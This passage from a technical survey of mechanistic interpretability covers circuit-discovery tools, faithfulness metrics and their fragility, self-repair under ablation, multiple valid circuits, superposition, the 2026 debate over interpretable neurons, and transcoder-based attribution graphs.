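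*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective in a public competition on the benchmark. Combining methods usually helps when they make different mistakes, and circuit-finding methods often disagree on the same task.

The ranking may not carry over to other kinds of model. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to image classifiers and report circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods, in a comparison that included EAP and EAP-IG. To make the counterfactuals, they cut the object out of each photograph and had another model fill in the background. They made the search feasible by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input. In GPT-2 small, the same step would reduce 32,491 edges to about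 2,000, but the circuit would no longer show which head receives a signal, or whether it enters through the query, key or value.

Until recently, researchers who wanted to compare methods had to combine code from separate projects. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released CircuitKIT, which offers 13 search algorithms. They have tested six, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They have checked the other seven, including relevance patching, only on GPT-2 with the sentences about two names. CircuitKIT doesn't include edge pruning, but it does include another method that trains a mask.

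CircuitKIT can also build counterfactual prompts from a user's own data, though two of its algorithms don't need them. Once it has a circuit, it can run six diagnostics and use the result to prune, edit or fine-tune the model. Seth and colleagues report several diagnostics because a single faithfulness score depends on the type of ablation, and changing it can reverse the ranking of the search methods.

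### Language models as circuit analysts

All of these searches return a list of components or edges, and someone still has to work out what each component does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, tested whether a language model can do that part. The researchers gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits, including those for choosing a name and for greater-than. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments with the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and revised its ideas until it settled on a description, making an average of 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then matched the descriptions with those in the original papers.

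The agent did fairly well by this measure, though it usually didn't fully agree with the experts. A simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one step, did about as well. Being able to design its own experiments therefore didn't consistently help the agent.

Some disagreements were the experts' fault. A published analysis calls head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published label would penalise it for an accurate observation.

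Agreement with a published circuit can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess the roles of components in others from superficial cues. In such cases, a correct description is not evidence that the agent found the answer through its experiments. The researchers propose an alternative test that needs no published answer, based on whether components are functionally interchangeable. They present it as a first step that addresses only some of these problems.

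## Does a circuit that passes its tests explain the behaviour?

Researchers who propose a circuit, whether they found it by hand or with a search algorithm, usually support it with an argument of this form:

1. The model still shows the behaviour after they ablate everything outside the circuit.
2. The behaviour disappears after they ablate the circuit itself.
3. The circuit is therefore the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

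A circuit can pass its tests without explaining the behaviour. A high score may reflect the ablation method more than the circuit. Ablation can also give a misleading estimate of a component's importance if other components change their output in response. A quite different circuit may pass the same tests. Removing the circuit may destroy the behaviour only because removing it would destroy almost any behaviour.

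### How the score depends on the procedure

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit for choosing between two names reaches 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the evaluation with small changes to the procedure.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | much higher |
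| Take replacement values from one three-name sentence instead of an average | lower, though the evidence is clear only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | higher than for the other name order |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | much higher |

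The last change matters because the full model's logit difference is very small on some sentences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 98% of the model's, but the percentages for the individual sentences are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In Miller and colleagues' data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Percentages for the less extreme sentences also varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

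Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit made of edges at particular positions should be tested by ablating edges at those positions. The median score on that test is well over 100% because the circuit leaves out parts of the model that normally reduce the logit difference, so the high score is not a success.

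Other choices in the test change which task the circuit has to perform. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include the heads that make the model predict a name, whereas under mean ablation over similar sentences it only needs the heads that select which name. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify the ablation as well as the prompts to define a task. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure, so readers can't rank two circuits by comparing a score of 87% in one paper with 90% in another.

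Other circuits also score far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model, where 1 would match the full model. As the researchers added more parts to the circuits, the scores moved towards 1, but slowly and with reversals.

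### What the rest of the model does after an ablation

The second premise relies on ablation to show how much a component matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and the change in that logit after resample ablation of the layer. They expected the change to be larger than the direct effect, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

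Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer's logit than before. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It could also be predicted fairly well from the ablated layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variance in compensation at layer 23 of 32. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that reduced the answer's logit less than they had before the ablation.

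These two kinds of compensation have different implications, as a toy example from the same work makes clear. A component copies an input $u$, so that $x = u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. Consider two versions of the later computation $f$:

$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $u$ be 3. With erasure, the output is $3 - 3 = 0$ in the intact model and still 0 after an ablation sets $x$ to zero. With repair, the output is $3 + 0 = 3$ before the ablation and $0 + 3 = 3$ afterwards. The ablation doesn't change the output in either case. Concluding that the component contributes nothing to the output is fair for erasure, because its contribution never gets there, but badly wrong for repair, because the component supplies the entire answer in the intact model.

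Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair for the same head varies widely between tokens, from close to zero to more than the head's contribution, in which case removing the head improves the prediction.

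Some of this repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the last layer normalisation enlarges every remaining contribution. If the spread changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{direct} .$$

Suppose a token has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they caution that the measure is rough. Zero ablation tends to change the scale most, and for one head in Pythia-160M it could raise the correct token's logit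 even where the head had been raising it too.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that were cancelling some of the head's output and stop when that output is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an analyst can't correct for the effect with one fixed list of neurons.

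Erasure may be more common in recent models than in GPT-2. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine similarity that far from zero. The pattern develops during pretraining and occurs without any ablation. They also found that a layer corrects more when the previous layer contributes more. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore reduce the next layer's correction as well. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so lessons from GPT-2 small may not apply to newer models.

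It is still unclear why models repair themselves. McGrath and colleagues saw self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which is further evidence that dropout isn't a necessary cause. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components correct whatever error remains in the prediction held in the residual stream, so a later head can make up for what an earlier one failed to contribute. In GPT-2 medium, they added three times the output of head 21.1 to that head's own input. The head's direct effect then fell, as it would if the head contributes less when its output is already present. Against this idea, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, and a circuit with many dependent steps gives a later head little opportunity to compensate.

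Self-repair weakens the second premise, but ablation is still useful for finding circuits. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so Rushing and Nanda expect the main ones to stand out even when ablation understates their importance. Mistakes are more likely near the cutoff for inclusion, where a component with a good replacement can be left out of the circuit while a less important one without a replacement is kept.

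### More than one circuit can pass

A second circuit could satisfy the two premises equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its subnetworks by itself, and 85 were perfectly accurate.

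They then tried to interpret the neurons in those circuits as logic gates. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and a network's activations may be consistent with either. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if activations above 0.2 count as 1, and "and" if only those above 0.7 do. Each of the 85 circuits had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

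Other researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and then searching for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables would. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network and found 159 mappings onto its neurons that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced this number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

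These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. "Or" and "and" in the example are two ways of rounding the same activations, and a circuit can pass a test of accuracy alone even if some of its parts do nothing. But the 159 mappings all passed an intervention test, and the two algorithms they support are different. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks on toy tasks may not behave like language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

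Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2 on the sentences about two names. They trained a mask over the model's edges, much as edge pruning does, but set the removed edges to zero instead of to counterfactual values. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
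| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Both circuits satisfy both premises, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

Chen and colleagues explain this by how contributions add up. Suppose six edges each add 1 to the logit difference and a total of 3 is enough for a safe answer. Any three edges then make a sufficient circuit. These 20 circuits form ten pairs, and the two circuits in each pair share no edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so it has an enormous number of candidate subsets. Chen and colleagues prove that faithful circuits with little overlap must exist under certain assumptions, including that the contributions are approximately linear.

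Their results also suggest a common core. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. The table also points to a common core, since the model without circuit A does no better than chance even though all but 96 of circuit B's edges remain. Either the shared edges are decisive or the edges outside both circuits interfere. In both cases, B does not look like an independent mechanism that could take over from A.

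Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 edges and found a three-edge circuit that is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the logits. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive nothing, so it probably spreads its attention about evenly over the sentence. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a very different rule from the one the whole model uses.

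Chen and colleagues argue that no edge is indispensable. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier left those circuits little better than chance. When the researchers excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. They could find good circuits without these edges only by treating the two name orders as separate tasks.

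Chen and colleagues' measure of accuracy is also lenient, because it requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. When they trained edge pruning on a loss of that kind, the two least similar circuits for the name task shared 6.4% of their combined edges, compared with 34% when they trained it to match the model's whole output distribution. A stricter target therefore leaves fewer alternatives, although 34% is still far from a single circuit. ACDC was also unstable. Changing the order in which it tested the heads within each layer produced circuits that had only 174 of their 608 combined edges in common.

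Someone who wants explanations mainly for practical purposes may not mind having several for the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues set out this view, on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. On this view, Wu and colleagues could defend the direction patches that Makelov and colleagues called an illusion, because the patches do change the output as intended. Chen and colleagues also regard the circuits they found as meaningful, with each circuit one valid realisation among many.

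This works well for descriptions that agree about everything their users want to know. The two formulations of mechanics do, but circuits A and B imply that an engineer should cut different edges to change the behaviour. Several circuits can still be useful for different purposes, as long as nobody presents one of them as the mechanism.

### The same components for different tasks

A circuit might also pass both tests because it contains parts that the model needs for almost any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani checked for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, choosing between two names, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

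For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit then consisted of the components found in at least half of the examples. They set this circuit to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on held-out examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B .$$

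A gap of zero means performance on a task drops no more when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They did all this for whole components (heads and MLP layers) and for individual MLP neurons.

| Units and search method | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | Median consistency |
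|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Components, relevance patching | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Component circuits are nearly the same from one example to the next, but ablating a task's own circuit does hardly more damage to it than ablating another task's circuit. Ablating neuron circuits does much more damage to their own task, but few of their neurons recur across examples, so they explain little about the task in general. One exception was the neuron circuit for the two names, whose ablation left accuracy on that task unchanged. Another was addition, where removing the components that belonged only to its own circuit took away 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

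The search method had a surprisingly large influence on which components were in the circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 100 components, the two methods' circuits would share about 37 and the two tasks' circuits about 72. The components EAP-IG finds may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

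In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the first token, which is where heads attend by default when they find nothing relevant. Zeroing such general-purpose components would hurt performance on any task, though the researchers report that mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

This complicates the finding by Merullo and colleagues that 78% of the important heads in GPT-2 medium were common to two tasks. The overlap could mean that the tasks share an algorithm or only that both need the same basic components. Merullo and colleagues had further evidence for a shared algorithm, since changing where the inhibition heads attended repaired performance on the second task as expected from the circuit. The results also don't carry over directly to circuits such as Wang and colleagues'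 original one. Wang and colleagues used counterfactual sentences with the same structure as the originals, which excludes many heads that any sentence would need, and they left the MLP layers intact.

Li and Subramani consider whether reuse is a strength of the models rather than a fault in the method. A model may generalise better because it applies the same retrieval operation in many contexts, and the shared components would then be worth studying in their own right. But an account of those components would explain how the model works in general, without explaining what it does differently for addition than for a science question.

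### Known circuits, statistical tests and proofs

Researchers can check a search method by running it on a model whose mechanism is already known. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Miller and colleagues used a compiled model that reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in this model, from the input to an attention head, carries only position information, which the model uses. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt (resample ablation) leaves this information intact, whereas setting it to zero destroys it. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

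This explains why ACDC had done poorly on compiled models when it used counterfactual activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for resample ablation instead, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. So the methods can work when a clean circuit exists, as it does in compiled models, but even there the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation.

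Their main drawback is that they are tiny and were not trained, so they may lack the redundancy that causes trouble in real models. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, addresses part of this by training transformers to implement a chosen circuit. Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of benchmark score a method by how well it matches one predefined circuit, and so assume there is only one to find. That assumption is reasonable for a model built around a single circuit, but a good score on such a model can't show that the assumption holds for GPT-2.

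Statistical tests can be applied to ordinary trained models. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains nothing unneeded. Of the six published circuits they tested, the synthetic ones, which had been built into their models, met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Such tests replace an arbitrary threshold with a comparison. Li and Subramani, for example, compared the effect of ablating each circuit with that of ablating a random set containing the same number of heads and MLP layers, which separates the effect of losing the circuit from that of losing any set of that size. But the researcher still has to choose an ablation and a metric, so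 statistical tests don't remove the dependence on those choices that Miller and colleagues found.

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed a much more demanding standard, which is to use the explanation to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy. For example, a small transformer has to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Someone who knows that the model's head attends most to the largest number and copies it can instead use 4,096 comparisons to check how strongly each number attracts attention relative to each other number, and then bound the effect of everything else. A correct explanation allows a short proof with a guaranteed accuracy close to the true one, while a wrong or incomplete explanation requires a longer proof or gives a weaker guarantee.

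Such a proof covers every input, so it doesn't depend on a choice of ablation or counterfactual. But it has to allow for the worst case in every part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover, and these worst cases add up. Gross and colleagues worked with very small transformers trained on a task like the one above. The circuit for choosing between two names leaves most of the 12 MLP layers unexplained, so a worst-case proof would probably guarantee nothing.

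## MLP layers, features and larger models

Freezing the attention patterns turns everything an attention head does into matrix multiplication, so path expansion works for attention-only models. It stops at an MLP layer, which computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

at each position, where $g$ acts on each neuron separately. The stream $x$ is a sum of contributions, but $g$ of a sum differs from the sum of the separate $g$'s. Take a neuron that uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero (GPT-2's GeLU is a smoother version). If head A sends it −2 and head B sends it 3, it outputs 1. With A alone it would output 0, and with B alone 3, so there is no fixed part of the output that belongs to either head.

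An analyst could freeze the neuron too, by fixing the ratio of its output to its input, which is 1 here. The shares are then −2 and 3, which add up to the neuron's output, 1. But if A sent −4 instead, the frozen neuron would output −1 and the real one 0. When a head's attention pattern is frozen, its OV circuit still describes what the head would copy from any token, but freezing a neuron leaves much less to study, because most of what a neuron does is activate on some inputs and stay off on others.

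### What the weights still show

The neuron's input is still a sum, and so is its effect on the stream. Consider a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, without layer normalisation. If $w_n$ holds neuron $n$'s input weights and $b_n$ is its bias, its activation at position $i$ is

$$a_n = g\Big(b_n + w_n^{\top} W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; w_n^{\top} W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j\Big).$$

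The product $w_n^{\top} W^h_{OV} W_E$ has one entry per vocabulary token, giving the amount that token adds to the neuron's input when head $h$ attends fully to it. The neuron adds $a_n W_U v_n$ to the logits, where $v_n$ holds its output weights. With 12 heads, 13 lists of token weights for the input and one for the output describe the neuron completely, given the attention patterns.

A neuron of this kind can fix the error that a single head makes with "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Suppose a head attends to "keep" with weight 0.9 and so contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the neuron's input, the current word "in" contributes 1 directly, and the bias is −2. The neuron's input is then $1.8 + 1 - 2 = 0.8$ at "in", −0.2 at "at", and −1 at an "in" with no "keep" before it. The neuron therefore activates only when both words are present. If each unit of activation adds 3 to the logit of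 "mind", the neuron adds 2.4 to that logit in the first case and nothing in the other two. This depends on the neuron's non-linearity, which also blocks path expansion.

In deeper models, neurons also feed later neurons through virtual weights. GPT-2 small has about 623 million such direct connections between neurons in different layers, not counting routes through attention heads. An analyst can compute any of them, but the connections explain something only if people can tell what the neurons at each end respond to.

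### Superposition

For years, most researchers doubted that they could, mainly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts.

A model can represent five concepts in a plane by assigning them unit vectors 72 degrees apart and measuring each concept by the dot product with its vector. If only "dog" is active, "dog" measures 1, its two neighbours 0.31 and the other two −0.81. A later layer can subtract 0.31 from every measurement and set negative results to zero, which leaves only "dog". If "dog" and "heart" are both active and "apple" lies between them, "dog" and "heart" measure only 0.19 each, while "apple" measures 0.62 even though it is absent. The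 scheme works as long as concepts seldom occur together. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles.

Superposition would make both neurons and residual directions hard to interpret. If one neuron's axis points along "dog", that neuron also responds to the two neighbouring concepts, so an analyst looking at its strongest examples would see a mixture of concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A measurement of 0.31 along the "dog" direction of the residual stream could mean a weak "dog" or a full-strength neighbour. Projecting a head's output onto a direction therefore doesn't show which feature the head wrote.

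One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The model's own neurons were harder to interpret, with a median score of 0 when a rater judged their interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14.

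### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. In it he revisits the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concludes that it detects a V shape common to both. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

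Cammarata attributes the illegible neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in model size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks most of the neurons that still mix ideas started with one idea and branched out during training. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

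His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, because a neuron in this kind of model can output values of either sign and each sign may have its own meaning.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
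| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata warns that the shares depend on how many weak activations the analyst counts and on what qualifies as one thing. The newsletter thezvi points out that they also don't compare directly with the 1.7% that his OpenAI project found interpretable in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from the same model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is over what he accepts as one meaning.

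Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it activates together with a neuron for socks, and that labelling each neuron would not reveal this. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

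In November, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though the researchers call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

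They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description of the subject a neuron responds to can be enough to separate it from random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, token by token. This recovered 73% of the damage that they considered recoverable. The results are good evidence that people can describe what neurons do when strongly active, but Nanda's worry remains, since a small average rise in loss can hide large errors on rare inputs.

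Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its effect on the output is always the same. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. That rate is per case, so it doesn't count a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

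Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is more necessary in the stream. GPT-2 small, for instance, has 48 neurons for every dimension of its stream. She also notes that when Bushnaq and colleagues split weight matrices into simple pieces, their method found fewer active pieces in MLP layers than there are neurons. If she is right, an analyst can use virtual weights to trace connections between neurons without interpreting the stream between them. The circuits might still be hard to generalise, because the neuron-level circuits that Li and Subramani found for a task hardly recurred from one example to the next.

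### Replacing MLP layers with sparse units

Many researchers instead replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few of its units active. Each unit, or feature, has an input direction $e$ and an output direction $d$, like a neuron. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced this approach to circuit analysis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and used it to revisit the greater-than task in GPT-2 small.

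Transcoders let researchers use the old algebra on new units. If feature $s$ is active at position $j$ with strength $f_s$, its contribution to the input of a later feature $t$ at position $i$, through one head, is

$$f_s\, A^h_{ij}\; e_t^{\top} W^h_{OV}\, d_s .$$

The first feature also contributes $f_s\, e_t^{\top} d_s$ directly to the second when both are at the same position. If $f_s$ is 4, the attention weight is 0.5 and the product of weights is 0.6, the first feature adds 1.2 to the second one's input through attention. With attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen, these two kinds of contribution account for the whole input of each feature, apart from constants and the transcoders' reconstruction error.

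In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic made this into a general method. Their features take input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists through several layers needs only one node. For each prompt they draw an attribution graph that connects the input tokens, the active features and the logits. The graph also has error nodes for the part of each MLP output that the features miss. They prune the graph, group similar features by hand, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

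A companion paper applied the method to Anthropic's Claude. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes one example, in which the model completes "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The model already represented words rhyming with "grab it" at the break between the two lines, though the researchers had expected the rhyme to appear only when the model reached the end of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a line with a different ending, so the feature influences what comes before the rhyme.

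Virtual weights, OV circuits, direct attribution and interventions all carry over from small models. Faithfulness is harder to establish, because the graph describes a substitute for the model. The error nodes make the substitute's output match the model's exactly on the prompt under study, but they can carry much of the influence, and their contents are unknown. The substitute may also respond differently from the original after an intervention. The graph contains only active features, so it leaves out any feature that matters because it is inactive. The Anthropic researchers reported satisfying explanations for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only part of the mechanism.

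Freezing the attention patterns leaves a further gap. A graph can show that a head moved "Mary" to the end of the sentence but not why it attended to "Mary". Kamath and colleagues addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) by expanding the score as well. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} f_s f_t\; d_s^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_t + \text{error terms},$$

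where $s$ runs over the features active at position $i$ and $t$ over those at $j$. This is the same expansion that split the score of a second-layer head into four parts, with features in place of earlier heads. It can show that a head attends somewhere because of one particular pair of features. But 50 active features at each position give 2,500 pairs for a single score, and a score affects attention only relative to the scores of the other positions. The expansion explains individual attention decisions, and a rule for the head still has to come from comparing many of them.

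### Training models that are easier to trace

Another option is to change the model before training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron or residual coordinate connects to only a few others. They then pruned the models to find the smallest circuits that still performed simple tasks on Python code.

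In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal in its values to copy the type. The division into QK and OV circuits therefore applies here down to individual neurons and coordinates. Ablation also works on these sparse models, and their circuits were much smaller than those of dense models with similar loss. However, a sparse model needs far more computation to match a dense one. The explanations also cover only a handful of simple tasks, and they apply to the new sparse model rather than to models already in use.

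Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, leave most weights unconstrained but restrict where information can go. They split the residual stream into a token stream, which only attention layers write to, and a context stream, which only MLP layers write to. Queries, keys and MLP inputs use the sum of the two, but values come only from the token stream. So an MLP layer can influence where a later head attends, but no head can copy an MLP layer's output to another position. In the strictest version, the token stream never changes after the embedding, so every head in every layer copies from the original tokens. This rules out V-composition but still allows Q- and K-composition.

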